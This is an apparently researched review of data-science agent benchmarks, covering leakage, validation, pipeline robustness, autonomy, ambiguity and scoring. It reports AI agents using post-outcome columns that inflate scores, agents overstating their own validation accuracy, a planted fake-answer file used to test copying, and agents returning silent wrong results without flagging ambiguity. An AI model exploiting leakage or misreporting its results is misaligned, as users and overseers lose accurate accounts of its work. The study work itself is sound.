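In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash used at least one leaking column in all ten of their runs if nobody told them when the prediction had to be made. Neither used one in any of ten runs when explicitly told to predict at admission. A Claude Fable 5.1 run avoided the leaking columns in both conditions. In August, the older models DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o broke the explicit instruction in nine and four of ten runs, respectively, but the full records of those runs are missing.

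The task was partly underspecified without the instruction, and the improvement shows that the newer models can follow the rule when someone states it. But the length of a stay is known only when the stay ends, so no useful prediction of death in hospital can include it. A competent analyst would drop the column or ask what the predictions are for. Ten clean runs are also too few to show that the instruction always works, because a model that leaked in 26% of runs would still produce ten clean ones in a row about once in twenty tries.

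Bao and colleagues also ran an ordinary selection procedure, with no language model, that adds whichever column most improves the validation score. It chose leaking columns too, because they raise the score, so the choice doesn't require an intention to cheat. The table shows how leaking columns affect the score for four fixed ways of building the model on artificial patient data. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model identifies the patients who die. A perfect model gets 1, and random ranking would get about 0.08 here because about 8% of the patients die.

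| Approach | Apparent score | Score without leaking columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model with all columns | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| The same with extra weight on deaths | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Model built to expert rules | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression without leaking columns | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A leaderboard based on the apparent scores would rank the simple model first and the expert rules last. Without the leaking columns, logistic regression leads and the expert rules are nearly level with the simple model. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 220 data-science tasks, where most solutions had at least one methodological failure and leakage was associated with higher accuracy. This is weak support, because SnipVote is a news digest whose machine-written summaries give no rates or methods.

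To detect leaks, Bao and colleagues record when each column becomes available and trace every new column back to its sources. A column built from several others counts as available only once all of its sources are. In one case, an agent combined length of stay and procedures into an undocumented "risk score". A search for suspicious column names would have missed it, but their check rejects any column whose origin is undeclared. No independent clinicians have yet confirmed the rules or the availability labels, and Bao and colleagues call LeakBench a testbed rather than a validated benchmark.

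### Leaks that a hidden test exposes

Leakage does not always inflate benchmark scores. In many benchmarks the agent never sees the outcomes for the test rows, so a good hidden test can expose a leak in the agent's own checks. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) provide the clearest example in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. They work for Everesteer, the company behind the prediction platform that supplied the data.

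Each row describes one futures contract on one trading day, with names and dates hidden so that a model can't use memorized market history. The agent has to predict how contracts will rank by volatility-adjusted return over a 20-day period that starts shortly after that day. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, averaged over four later years. A gap of 41 trading days separates the training data from the first test period, so no training outcome overlaps with a test outcome.

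The agents didn't know these test outcomes, so they estimated their accuracy by holding out some of the training data. In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent held out randomly chosen days, it reported a correlation more than 0.2 above its real score. Typical scores in the study were 0.11 to 0.13, so these agents claimed roughly three times their real scores, or more.

The overlap between days explains the error. A 20-day return that starts on Tuesday shares 19 of its 20 days with one that starts on Wednesday, and the inputs for the two days are almost the same. If an agent holds out a fifth of the days at random, 96% of the held-out days will have at least one direct neighbour in the training data (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). The model can do well by finding the neighbour and repeating its outcome, which it can't do for a future period. The 115 runs that validated on later days gave generally accurate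 estimates, with a median claim 0.009 below the real score. Three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 overstated theirs, for reasons that are unclear from the agents' descriptions.

The leak therefore inflated the performance the agents reported, but not their benchmark scores on the hidden test. It may even have lowered those scores, if it led the agents to choose a worse model. A manager who relied on the agents' reports would have been badly misled.

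Bencsik and colleagues also tested for a cruder shortcut, copying answers. They left a file of fake answers where an agent that searched the computer would find it. An agent that copied the file would have matched the fake answers closely, but no run matched them better than chance.

Whether a hidden test exposes an unsound step depends on whether the test data have the same flaw:

| Unsound step | What happens on the hidden test |
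| --- | --- |
| The agent validates on random days whose outcomes overlap with training days | The test exposes the error if it covers a later period, after a long enough gap |
| The agent selects columns or creates artificial cases before setting aside validation rows | The test exposes the error, because the agent has no outcomes for the test rows |
| The model uses a column that people fill in after the event | The test shares the flaw if its rows contain that column |
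| The same customers appear in the training and test files | The test shares the flaw |
| The agent copies a published solution to the same task | The test rewards the copy |

In the first two steps, the agent made the mistake within its own share of the data. In the other three, the designers or the agent's sources introduced it, and keeping the test outcomes secret doesn't prevent it. MLE-bench's designers divided the public training data of each competition into new training and test sets. Randomly dividing overlapping daily records would have reproduced the financial agents' mistake in the benchmark itself, so how designers divide the data matters as much as secrecy.

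A hidden test that is separated in time from the training data can be free of leakage and still cover an unusual period. The financial data include a practice period before the four test years, also well separated from the training data. In that practice period, 96% of valid runs had a negative score, although 98% had positive scores in all four test years. Anyone who scored the agents on the practice period alone would have concluded that nearly all of them had failed.

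### Pipelines that are right once

A data pipeline raises a different difficulty, because its work isn't over when the grader checks the table. Many pipelines in ArrivalBench passed Kothari's single test and later produced wrong tables, and the design makes it possible to blame the pipeline for this. Each task has a complete log of events, such as sales. A delivery schedule divides the log into batches, and may delay, repeat or reorder events or interrupt a batch halfway. After the last batch, the following must hold for every schedule:

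table built by the pipeline = table computed from the complete log at once

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the schedule, so a pipeline that handles deliveries properly will always match it. Kothari counts crashes separately from wrong tables. Someone will notice a crash immediately, but a wrong revenue figure may go unnoticed for months.

The agents were told that their script would run once per batch on a database that persisted between batches, but not that deliveries might go wrong. They could revise the script up to twice if it failed the single test. The table shows five of the 11 models.

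| Model | Passed the single test | Of those, later wrong without an error message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

The single test accepted every pipeline from Claude Sonnet 5, including the half that later went wrong. As a measure of the ability to build pipelines for daily use, the test had a false-pass rate of 100% for that model, and its score contains no information about that ability.

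Kothari counts DA-Code, ELT-Bench, KramaBench and AgenticDataBench among seven benchmarks in which agents produce something an operator could run again, but it is graded only once. The criticism fits ELT-Bench well. It is less convincing for DA-Code, where most tasks require a single analysis, set of predictions or chart, such as the Sheffield rainfall histogram. These outputs don't need to handle duplicate deliveries of data.

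The wrong tables also may not show a lack of skill. When Kothari added one paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order, silent errors fell to zero for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These models could evidently write a robust pipeline but didn't always do so unasked. The warning helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less. Its silent errors fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, mostly because it added rules that stopped the program when a duplicate arrived. Its failure rate, counting both kinds, fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%.

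A prompt can also cause the error. The pipeline that counted a repeated sale twice came from an experiment in which Kothari told the agent to insert an event only if it was "not already present". The agent checked only the stored history, which did not yet contain either copy. Kothari had thought the instruction was complete, much like the benchmark authors who left out steps that seemed obvious to them.

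Kothari calls handling such deliveries baseline competence, but his small test of people gives this little support. Four data engineers wrote 19 pipelines for five of the tasks, without the warning. Only 68.4% passed the single test, and of the usable ones that passed, 57.1% later silently produced a wrong table. The models' rates on the same five tasks ranged from 0% to 68.0%. The engineers were unpaid and, unlike the agents, could not revise their work after a failed test, which may explain their low pass rate but not why so many of the pipelines that passed broke later.

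## What full autonomy adds to a task

Most data-science benchmarks test agents under full autonomy. The agent receives the task and the files and must finish without a plan, hint, clarification or correction from a person, so it gets no help like Kothari's warning about faulty deliveries. The third premise then fails for a buyer who wants an assistant, because the score probably understates how well the agent would do with a person's help. Experiments that remove one demand at a time give some idea of how large the difference is.

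### Demands besides the analysis

Finding the data can be a large job in itself. Lai and colleagues made it part of KramaBench because they considered tasks with a single file or preprocessed data too simple. The benchmark's astronomy section alone has about 1,500 tables, according to *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026). On small, clean databases from BIRD, that paper's tool selects tables with an average F1 score of 95.8%, where missing a table or adding an unnecessary one lowers the score. A benchmark with a handful of tidy tables therefore hardly tests the ability to find data.

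The agent also has to plan its steps, decide what vague words mean without asking anyone, and check its own work. Zhou and colleagues explain that checking is hard because a flawed assumption can lead to a plausible result with no error message, and when a message does appear, it often describes a symptom rather than the step that caused the problem.

Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues found that success on DA-Code rose sharply over the first five to ten steps and then levelled off. More runs finished after that, but most of them apparently produced wrong results. Other agents misread the task and stopped too early, with incomplete results.

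### How errors compound

Suppose a task has five stages: finding the files, interpreting the request, planning, computing and checking. If the agent gets each stage right 80% of the time and the stages are independent, its success rate for the whole task is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Now suppose a person looks at the work after every stage, and catches and corrects half of the errors. The success rate at each stage rises to 90%, and the rate for the whole task becomes

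0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The same agent completes 33% of tasks alone and 59% with help. An agent that scores 30% on tasks that require five correct stages may be getting each stage right 79% of the time.

Treating failures at different stages as independent is a simplification. An agent that fails on the same fifth of the tasks at all five stages completes 80% of them, while one that fails on a different fifth at each stage completes none. Real failures probably cluster, because a messy dataset makes several stages harder at once. Agents can also go back and correct earlier mistakes. For example, an agent that finds negative ages in a table may realise it loaded the wrong column.

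*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* notes that a misinterpretation at the start carries through to later stages. Counting the resulting damage as a new error at each stage, and then multiplying the stages' success rates, makes the agent look worse than it is. The multiplication is exact only if 80% is each stage's success rate on tasks where all the earlier stages went right.

### Supplying a plan

Huang and colleagues removed the need to plan by giving GPT-4 step-by-step plans written by an annotator, in addition to the usual short instructions. This raised its score on 100 randomly chosen DA-Code tasks from 31.5 to 39.7.

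With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, more than the gain of 8.2, if we treat each task as a pass or a failure and the two runs as separate samples. The real margin should be narrower because both runs used the same tasks, but it depends on how many tasks changed result. If the plan turned ten failures into passes and two passes into failures, the margin would be about 7 points and the gain would be clear. If those numbers were 18 and ten, the margin would be about 10 points and the gain could be due to chance. The published averages fit both cases. The score varied only between 30.8 and 32.3 as the number of earlier steps the agent could remember changed, which is some reason to think the plan had a real effect.

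The gain can't be credited to planning alone, though Huang and colleagues take it as evidence that planning ability matters. Their plans also reflect work a person had already done to explore the files and settle some of the unclear points, as the eight steps for the trip-records task show. The gain therefore measures the value of a well-informed colleague's notes, which a buyer with analysts would want to know.

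The gain is also about the size that the five-stage example predicts. Making one of the five stages perfect raises the overall success rate only from 33% to 41%, because the agent can still fail at the other four. So the demands together could cause most of the failures even if removing one of them produces only a small gain.

### Supplying the right files

*Fail Loudly*, which introduced the data-analysis scaffold RADAR, tested how much having to search for files affects performance on KramaBench. Each scaffold used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran once with the whole collection of files and once with only the files the reference solution needs.

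| Scaffold | Whole collection | Right files supplied | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DS-Guru | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.025 |
| Data Interpreter | 0.301 | 0.382 | 0.081 |
| AutoGen | 0.372 | 0.522 | 0.150 |
| DA-Agent | 0.467 | 0.511 | 0.044 |
| DS-STAR | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.096 |
| smolagents Deep Research | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.013 |
| RADAR | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.024 |

Giving the six older scaffolds the right files raised their best score only from 0.532 to 0.580, but those two scores come from different scaffolds. DS-STAR's own score rose by twice that difference, and AutoGen's by three times. Even with the right files, all six lost at least 0.42 of the available credit, so finding the files was not their main problem.

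The small differences in the table aren't very reliable. When given the right files, smolagents fell from 0.533 to 0.402 on environmental questions, and DA-Agent fell from 0.651 to 0.503 on wildfire questions. Knowing which files to use shouldn't make a question harder, so chance probably explains much of these drops.

### How people did on the same tasks

The experts in KramaBench's human study averaged 0.768, and their scores ranged from 0.583 in archaeology to 1.000 in biomedicine. *Fail Loudly* lists their scores alongside results for the whole collection of files, where RADAR scored 0.723, or 0.738 when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. On wildfire questions, RADAR with DeepSeek scored 0.809, compared with 0.662 for the experts.

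This isn't a controlled comparison. The experts took part in the earlier study, while RADAR's developers ran the agents later and gave each of them up to 25 rounds of decisions per task. Still, the experts' results are a more realistic standard for the agents than a perfect score. An agent at 0.484 has earned under half of the available credit, but 63% of what the experts earned. The experts surely made mistakes, but they would also have lost credit wherever a question had two readings or a wrong reference answer, so even a perfect analyst might not score 1.

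### What the scaffold contributes

GPT-4's scores in four scaffolds on DA-Code, from 6.7 to 31.5, differ partly because some runs delivered nothing. X-Agent produced a result on 38.7% of the tasks, AutoGen on 78.8%, OpenDevin on 96.0% and DA-Agent on 99.5%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks with a result gives averages of about 17, 24, 27 and 32. So even when GPT-4 delivered something, its work scored almost twice as high in the best scaffold as in the worst. (The comparison is rough, because the scaffolds finished different tasks.)

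Newer models also depend on their scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR raised the best earlier score from 46.4% to 52.9% on DA-Code and from 32.9% to 52.4% on DABstep, and it also led on KramaBench. RADAR's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, but the gains are large, and turning off parts of RADAR shows where some of the gains come from.

One part of RADAR checks the agent's operations against what the agent has already seen in the data. Suppose the agent has listed every value in a country column, found only "USA" and "Canada", and then filters for "United States". RADAR rejects the query and returns the actual values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, RADAR lets the query run, since the value might appear further down. Another agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. An older scaffold joined them without specifying which rows belonged together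 and produced a table of 25 rows. RADAR blocked the join, and the agent paired the entries by rank. Without these checks and the accompanying repairs, RADAR's score fell by 10.2 points on DABstep, 7.7 on KramaBench and 2.3 on DA-Code.

An attentive colleague would have caught both mistakes. A scaffold like RADAR does some of a supervisor's work in software, so "autonomous" scores differ partly because some scaffolds include more supervision than others. The best scaffold can also depend on the model. Among the older scaffolds on KramaBench, smolagents led with DeepSeek, but DA-Agent led with GPT-5.6 Luna, by 0.610 to 0.504. A model's low score in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about what it could do in another.

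### Working through a desktop

Some benchmarks add demands that have little to do with data. In *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), agents do data science on an ordinary Linux desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a browser. The agent sees a screenshot and, in one setting, also gets a structured description of the windows and buttons. It works by moving the mouse and typing, and can take up to 15 actions per task. A script then checks the results, with a language model judging some charts, and a task counts as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the credit.

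The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 56.7% of the 275 tasks. Two applied scientists and a master's graduate solved 85.1% in the same environment. Newer models have since come out, so the gap may have narrowed.

These scores probably don't mainly measure data-science skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which loaded the data in 96% of ELT-Bench's tasks, solved only 9.2% of the tasks on this benchmark, while the older GPT-4o solved 24.5%. Rahman and colleagues traced 80% of GPT-4o's failures to grounding, which means connecting an intended action to the right place on the screen, a skill separate from knowing statistics.

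For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the causes were more mixed. The published percentages correspond to 119 failures:

| Main cause of failure | Failed tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Errors in the code | 52 |
| Grounding on the screen | 39 |
| Errors in reasoning | 17 |
| Trouble with the terminal | 11 |

If all 50 runs that failed at using the screen or the terminal had succeeded, the score would have been 75%. That figure is generous, since some of those runs would have failed later for another reason. The other 69 failures, a quarter of all tasks, were in coding and reasoning, which an analyst needs on any computer.

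Easing a single demand raised GPT-4o's success rate only slightly. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 actions increased the rate from 24.5% to 25.8%. When GPT-4o received only screenshots, telling it to prefer the command line increased the rate from 19.3% to 20.7%, though it still had to find and operate the terminal window through the screen.

DSAgentBench also provides a rough test of how errors compound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 63.9% of single-stage tasks and 51.2% of multi-stage tasks. If multi-stage tasks had only two independent stages, each as hard as a single-stage task, the expected rate would be 41%. One likely reason the actual drop is smaller is that an agent that can handle the desktop in one stage can usually handle it in the next. The two groups of tasks may also differ in other ways.

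### Wrong results that look normal

The failures of DS-STAR in *Fail Loudly* are good evidence that low scores don't mostly reflect awkward conditions, although the evidence so far could suggest that they do. DS-STAR, the strongest older scaffold on two of the paper's three benchmarks, scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks from KramaBench, DA-Code and DABstep. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. It delivered nothing in only 84.

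These errors are silent, and many concern the substance of the analysis. The most common was wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows or period, which affected 17.6% of all delivered results. Wrong transformations, such as bad joins, affected 12.4%. RADAR reduced wrong transformations to 3.7%, but wrong scope or selection only to 15.6%. A script can detect that a join has multiplied the rows much more easily than it can detect that the agent used all customers when the manager wanted only last year's.

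The count of 405 silent errors is accurate only if the benchmarks' reference answers and grading are correct. DA-Code once failed an agent for rounding prices to two decimals, and an audit of zero-scoring runs would probably count that as an output error. The real number of silent errors is therefore likely to be lower. But this agent still usually failed by giving a wrong answer that someone might have used. Even if a third of the 405 were false failures, 270 would remain, more than three times the number of runs that delivered nothing.

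### Whether guessing is part of the job

Some scope errors arise from unclear requests, and researchers disagree about whether an agent should lose credit for them. The ELT-Bench auditors thought it should, and there is a good case for this view. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* gives "analyze sales trends" as a typical request. An assistant who asked about the period, region, product line, purpose and every rounding rule would save little time. Good analysts settle most of these points from context, and agents that can't do the same are less useful.

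If the instruction and the files support two readings equally well, even a skilled agent has no more than an even chance of picking the one used in the reference answer. Passing is then a matter of luck, and the task is not a valid test of analysis.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, built tasks of this kind by hiding which column the agent should predict in 51 prediction tasks from DSBench. In a bike-rental task, for example, the original instruction was to predict the column "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a false target called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". The false target has the same distribution of values as the real one, and the researchers adjusted it so that, in most tasks, models could predict the two about equally well. Each agent worked on the clear version, the ambiguous version, and the ambiguous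 version with permission to ask one question of up to 50 words before modelling. A language model that knew the answer replied truthfully.

| Model | Score, clear | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question allowed | Wrong target, without and with the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63%, 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59%, 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47%, 18% |
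| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43%, 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39%, 4% |

The rates of wrong targets are about what guessing between two equally plausible columns would produce. An agent that always chose "val_1" would be wrong on 39% of the tasks, because "val_1" was the real target in 31 of the 51. The more serious finding is that the agents almost never told the user about the ambiguity. They couldn't ask a question in the ambiguous condition, but they could have written a warning. Their final answers gave the user a chance to correct the choice in at most 4% of runs, although some of the agents' working notes had acknowledged the ambiguity.

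It therefore seems reasonable to treat working out what a request means as part of an analyst's competence when the files or common practice can settle it. When they can't, a competent analyst notices the gap and either asks or states the assumption. A script that compares one table with one reference gives an agent no credit for doing either. An agent that writes "I took the 2010 season to mean 2009/10" gets the same zero as one that never noticed the choice.

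Graders could record whether an agent notices that a task is ambiguous and how it responds. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague questions into those that ask for clarification, those that answer under a stated assumption, and those that show no awareness of the ambiguity. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with a manual classification of a sample of 192 responses (kappa = 0.92).

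### Tests that let agents ask

Until recently, hardly any benchmark for data-science agents let the agent ask questions. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of evaluations of AI assistants and agents for data science, describes autonomy as a spectrum. At the low end, a person gives the system one specific task at a time. In the middle, the system chooses its own steps but consults a person at each step or only when it has finished. At the high end, it acts alone. Most evaluations test one of the two ends. Of the 19 agent evaluations in the survey, only three include a user who interacts with the agent, and in all three a language model plays that user.

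In IDA-Bench, one of the three, the simulated user knows the main insights from a strong human solution and gives them to the agent as instructions over several turns. The researchers measure how prediction accuracy changes with the number of exchanges. Testini and colleagues say this is the only evaluation in their survey that begins to measure the trade-off between autonomy and reliability. But if an agent tries an approach that a simulated user's notes don't cover, the user may have no useful answer.

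Permission to ask questions helps only if the agent uses it well. Stoisser and colleagues tested one prompt that encouraged questions and another that discouraged them. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous target and on none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But when the missing information was the metric used to score the work, GPT-5.4 never asked with the same prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5% of the tasks. With the encouraging prompt, agents asked more often about real gaps but also asked needless questions on clear tasks. On the tasks with targets, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style preferences. No model handled both kinds of ambiguity well with either prompt.

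Two newer benchmarks point to similar differences outside predictive modelling. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks with information missing. One agent that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to write the output and how to sort it. When it got the full instruction, it finished without asking anything. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs in which agents operating websites had ambiguous tasks and could ask questions. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while the task still had at least two plausible readings that required different choices. Only three successes followed a helpful reply. Counting all 78 as evidence of understanding would mostly reward lucky or habitual guesses.

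Training can probably improve an agent's judgment about when to ask a question. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this. It asked on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. The instructions were general requests rather than data-science tasks.

### What a low score says about a supervised agent

If the tasks and the grading are sound, a low autonomous score is good evidence that nobody should use the agent's unreviewed work on similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how the agent would do with an analyst who supplies a plan, points to the files and answers questions. In the experiments above, each kind of help raised scores, by anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. These gains can't be added together, because a good plan often names the files and clarifies the request. None of the experiments gave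 one agent all three kinds of help, and GPT-4's gain from a plan may not carry over to current models.

How much a supervisor's corrections help depends on how many errors the supervisor notices. In the five-stage example, a person who catches a quarter of the errors at each stage raises the success rate from 33% to 44%, and one who catches nine in ten raises it to 90%. Silent errors make the lower figure more plausible, especially if the supervisor sees only the finished work. DS-STAR delivered 970 results, and 405 of them were silent errors by the benchmarks' count. A reviewer who rejected half of those errors and no correct work would accept 767 results, about 26% of which would be wrong.

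Checking an agent's selection of customers can take nearly as long as doing the analysis, because the reviewer may have to open the same files and make the same choices. Testini and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations consider human labour as well as the quality of the result. They cite a test of general-purpose agents in which commercial models needed a median of 2.4 human corrections per task, while open-source models needed between five and eight.

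One agent can therefore be much more useful to an analyst than another, even if both score 30%. The analyst knows where to step in if an agent stops with a question or an error message whenever it can't do a task, but has to check every result if the agent always returns a tidy table.

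## How separate results become one score

Two agents with the same total may also be good at different things, because a benchmark total averages results from different kinds of tasks. The fourth premise is that this total represents the separate results fairly and still applies to the agents in question. GPT-4's score of 30.5 on DA-Code is a convenient test case because Huang and colleagues published the separate results behind it.

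### The make-up of DA-Code's 30.5

GPT-4 averaged 30.4 on data wrangling, 48.4 on machine learning and 24.6 on exploratory analysis. These categories have 100, 100 and 300 tasks, so the total is

(1 × 30.4 + 1 × 48.4 + 3 × 24.6) / 5 = 30.5

With equal weights, GPT-4 would have scored 34.5. The weights can also change which model leads. GPT-4o's total of 29.1 was lower than GPT-4's, but it did better at data wrangling, where it scored 33.3. If the triple weight went to wrangling instead of exploratory analysis, GPT-4o would lead by 33.8 to 32.8. A company that mainly needs its files cleaned might prefer GPT-4o despite its lower total, although its three-point lead in wrangling, measured on 100 tasks, may be chance.

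The machine-learning tasks give partial credit, so the 30.5 is also not the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved. Its average of 48.4 on those 100 tasks could come from 48 results as good as the best known solution and 52 near zero, or from 100 results about halfway between the baseline and the best. Tables and charts score 0 or 1, so the other two averages correspond to about 104 correct results out of 400. Depending on the machine-learning results, GPT-4 earned full marks on between 21% and 30% of all 500 tasks. In their analysis of how success grows with the number of steps, Huang and colleagues count any score above zero as a success. By that definition, GPT-4 succeeded on between 31% and 41% of the tasks.

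Two much higher percentages appear beside the total, but neither measures correctness. GPT-4 delivered a result on 99.4% of the tasks, and 76.8% of the code it wrote ran successfully. Tasks where it delivered nothing account for at most 0.6 of the 69.5 points it lost.

For weaker models, the total doesn't separate failing to deliver a result from delivering a wrong one. DeepSeek-Coder-33B delivered a result on only 31.9% of the tasks and scored 10.8 overall. It therefore averaged about 34 on the tasks it finished, compared with 31 for GPT-4. It probably finished the easier tasks, so the higher average doesn't make it the better analyst. A model that finished every task but got nearly all of them wrong could also have scored 10.8.

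### One wrong column

In ELT-Bench, a data model passes only if every reference column matches, so a small error rate for columns can become a large one for data models. The benchmark has 2,494 columns in 203 data models, or about 12 each. According to *ELT-Bench-Verified*, the original script wrongly failed 156 of the 2,202 columns in one comparison, or 7.1%. If these faults struck columns independently, the chance that a fully correct data model with 12 columns passed would be

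(1 − 0.071)¹² ≈ 0.41

Even this figure is slightly too high. Every column in a fully correct data model is correct, and the script failed about 9% of the correct columns, which would lower the chance to about 32%.

The actual damage was much smaller. Of the 61 data models that passed under the repaired script, 46 (75%) had passed before. The faults must therefore cluster to some extent. For example, a script that mishandles percentages will fail every percentage column in the same table. Correct data models may also have fewer columns than average, since fewer columns mean fewer chances for a mistake. If faults were independent and occurred at the 9% rate, 75% of three-column data models would still pass.

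The same rule strongly affects how the agent's own mistakes count. After the repairs, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 78% or 84% of the graded columns, depending on which of two inconsistent counts is right. With that same output, it passed 32.5% of the data models and 18% of the whole tasks.

The best choice among them depends on who will use the work. Someone who loads a table straight into a financial report needs every column to be right. An analyst who checks the table and repairs one column would learn more from the column rate, although that rate counts a customer name copied from the source as much as a revenue figure that took three joins to compute.

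*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter elsewhere. Its corpus combines 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks store several checks for each task, and none of the three is devoted to data science.

| Benchmark | Every check must pass | Average share of checks passed | At least half must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
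| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The legal tasks have about 60 checks each. If the checks were independent, an agent would need to pass each one 98.9% of the time to have an even chance of passing all 60. Readers can therefore infer very little from a score of 0.2% about how much of the work was right.

The agents ranked almost the same under strict scoring and partial credit, with rank correlations of 0.975, 0.986 and 1.000. Only five agents took the legal benchmark, and with five agents the correlation is 0.975 if strict scoring ties two of them and leaves the others in place. So few agents give only weak evidence about rankings in general, but the result fits the pattern that the choice of grader changes scores more than ranks.

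### Pass or fail, or graded credit

Pass/fail scoring also does not record how good a passing result is. In one task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the measurement. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reran 13 tasks of this type and kept the measurements. On a portfolio-optimisation task, every run of three models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times with Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times with the other two.

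The researchers also rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. For the five that release more than pass/fail results, they compared three scoring rules: pass/fail, partial credit that stops at a reference result, and credit that continues beyond the reference. They then sorted the top ten agents (seven on SWE-fficiency) into tiers of agents whose scores are too close to separate statistically, so more tiers mean a finer ranking.

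| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, credit up to the reference | Tiers, credit beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster existing software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's research and software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | – |

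On ALE-Bench, the reference is the median human contestant. The best agents beat that contestant on nearly every problem, so neither pass/fail scoring nor partial credit below the reference can separate them. When Dong and colleagues instead required agents to match the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem, so the higher bar couldn't separate those models either.

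Graded credit didn't help on MLE-bench, because the medals still separated the leading agents well. Few runs surpassed the gold medal, which was the reference score there. Dong and colleagues add that Kaggle metrics are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme results carried too much weight and blurred the ranking. Suppose the median competitor reaches 0.900 and a gold medal requires 0.905. An agent that scores 0.915 would earn three times the credit of one that just reaches gold, for an improvement of only 0.010, and a lucky run could have the same effect.

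For positive quantities such as running time, Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score:

score = min(3, max(0, log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base)))

Here *J* is the agent's result, *J*_base a baseline and *J*_ref the reference. An invalid result scores 0. Suppose a query originally takes 40 seconds and an expert's version takes 10. An agent that cuts the time to 20 seconds scores log(20/40) / log(10/40) = 0.5, and one that reaches 2.5 seconds scores 2. An agent that reaches 0.1 seconds would score 4.3, but the formula caps scores at 3 so that one task can't dominate the average. The logarithm gives every halving of the time the same credit, whether from 40 seconds to 20 or from 10 to 5. Kaggle metrics have no natural zero, so the researchers recommend scoring them linearly, with the same limits.

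DA-Code's machine-learning formula is also linear but is capped at 1, the score for matching the best known solution. Removing the cap would probably change little for now, since the best average in a September 2026 comparison was only 62.6. Most of DA-Code's other tasks have a correct answer that can't be improved on, such as a table of average prices, so graded credit can only mean partial credit for incomplete work.

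### Sampling error

A total is also an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work and each one either passes or fails, the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

KramaBench has 104 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25 / 104) = 0.049, or about 5 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. With DA-Code's 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Partial credit usually makes the standard error somewhat smaller. Designers also tend to choose tasks by hand, which adds uncertainty the formula leaves out.

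On KramaBench, *Fail Loudly* reported scores of 0.484 for the scaffold DS-STAR and 0.467 for DA-Agent. The difference amounts to less than two tasks, which is too small to be a reason to prefer DS-STAR. RADAR led the best older scaffold by 19 points. That is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, even if we treat the two runs as separate samples, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

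DABstep looks more precise than it is. According to Egg and colleagues, its 378 hard tasks are variants of only 23 core questions. An agent that misunderstands a fee rule will probably fail most variants of the same question. If *m* is the number of variants per question and *r* the correlation between an agent's results on them, the 378 tasks are worth about

378 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

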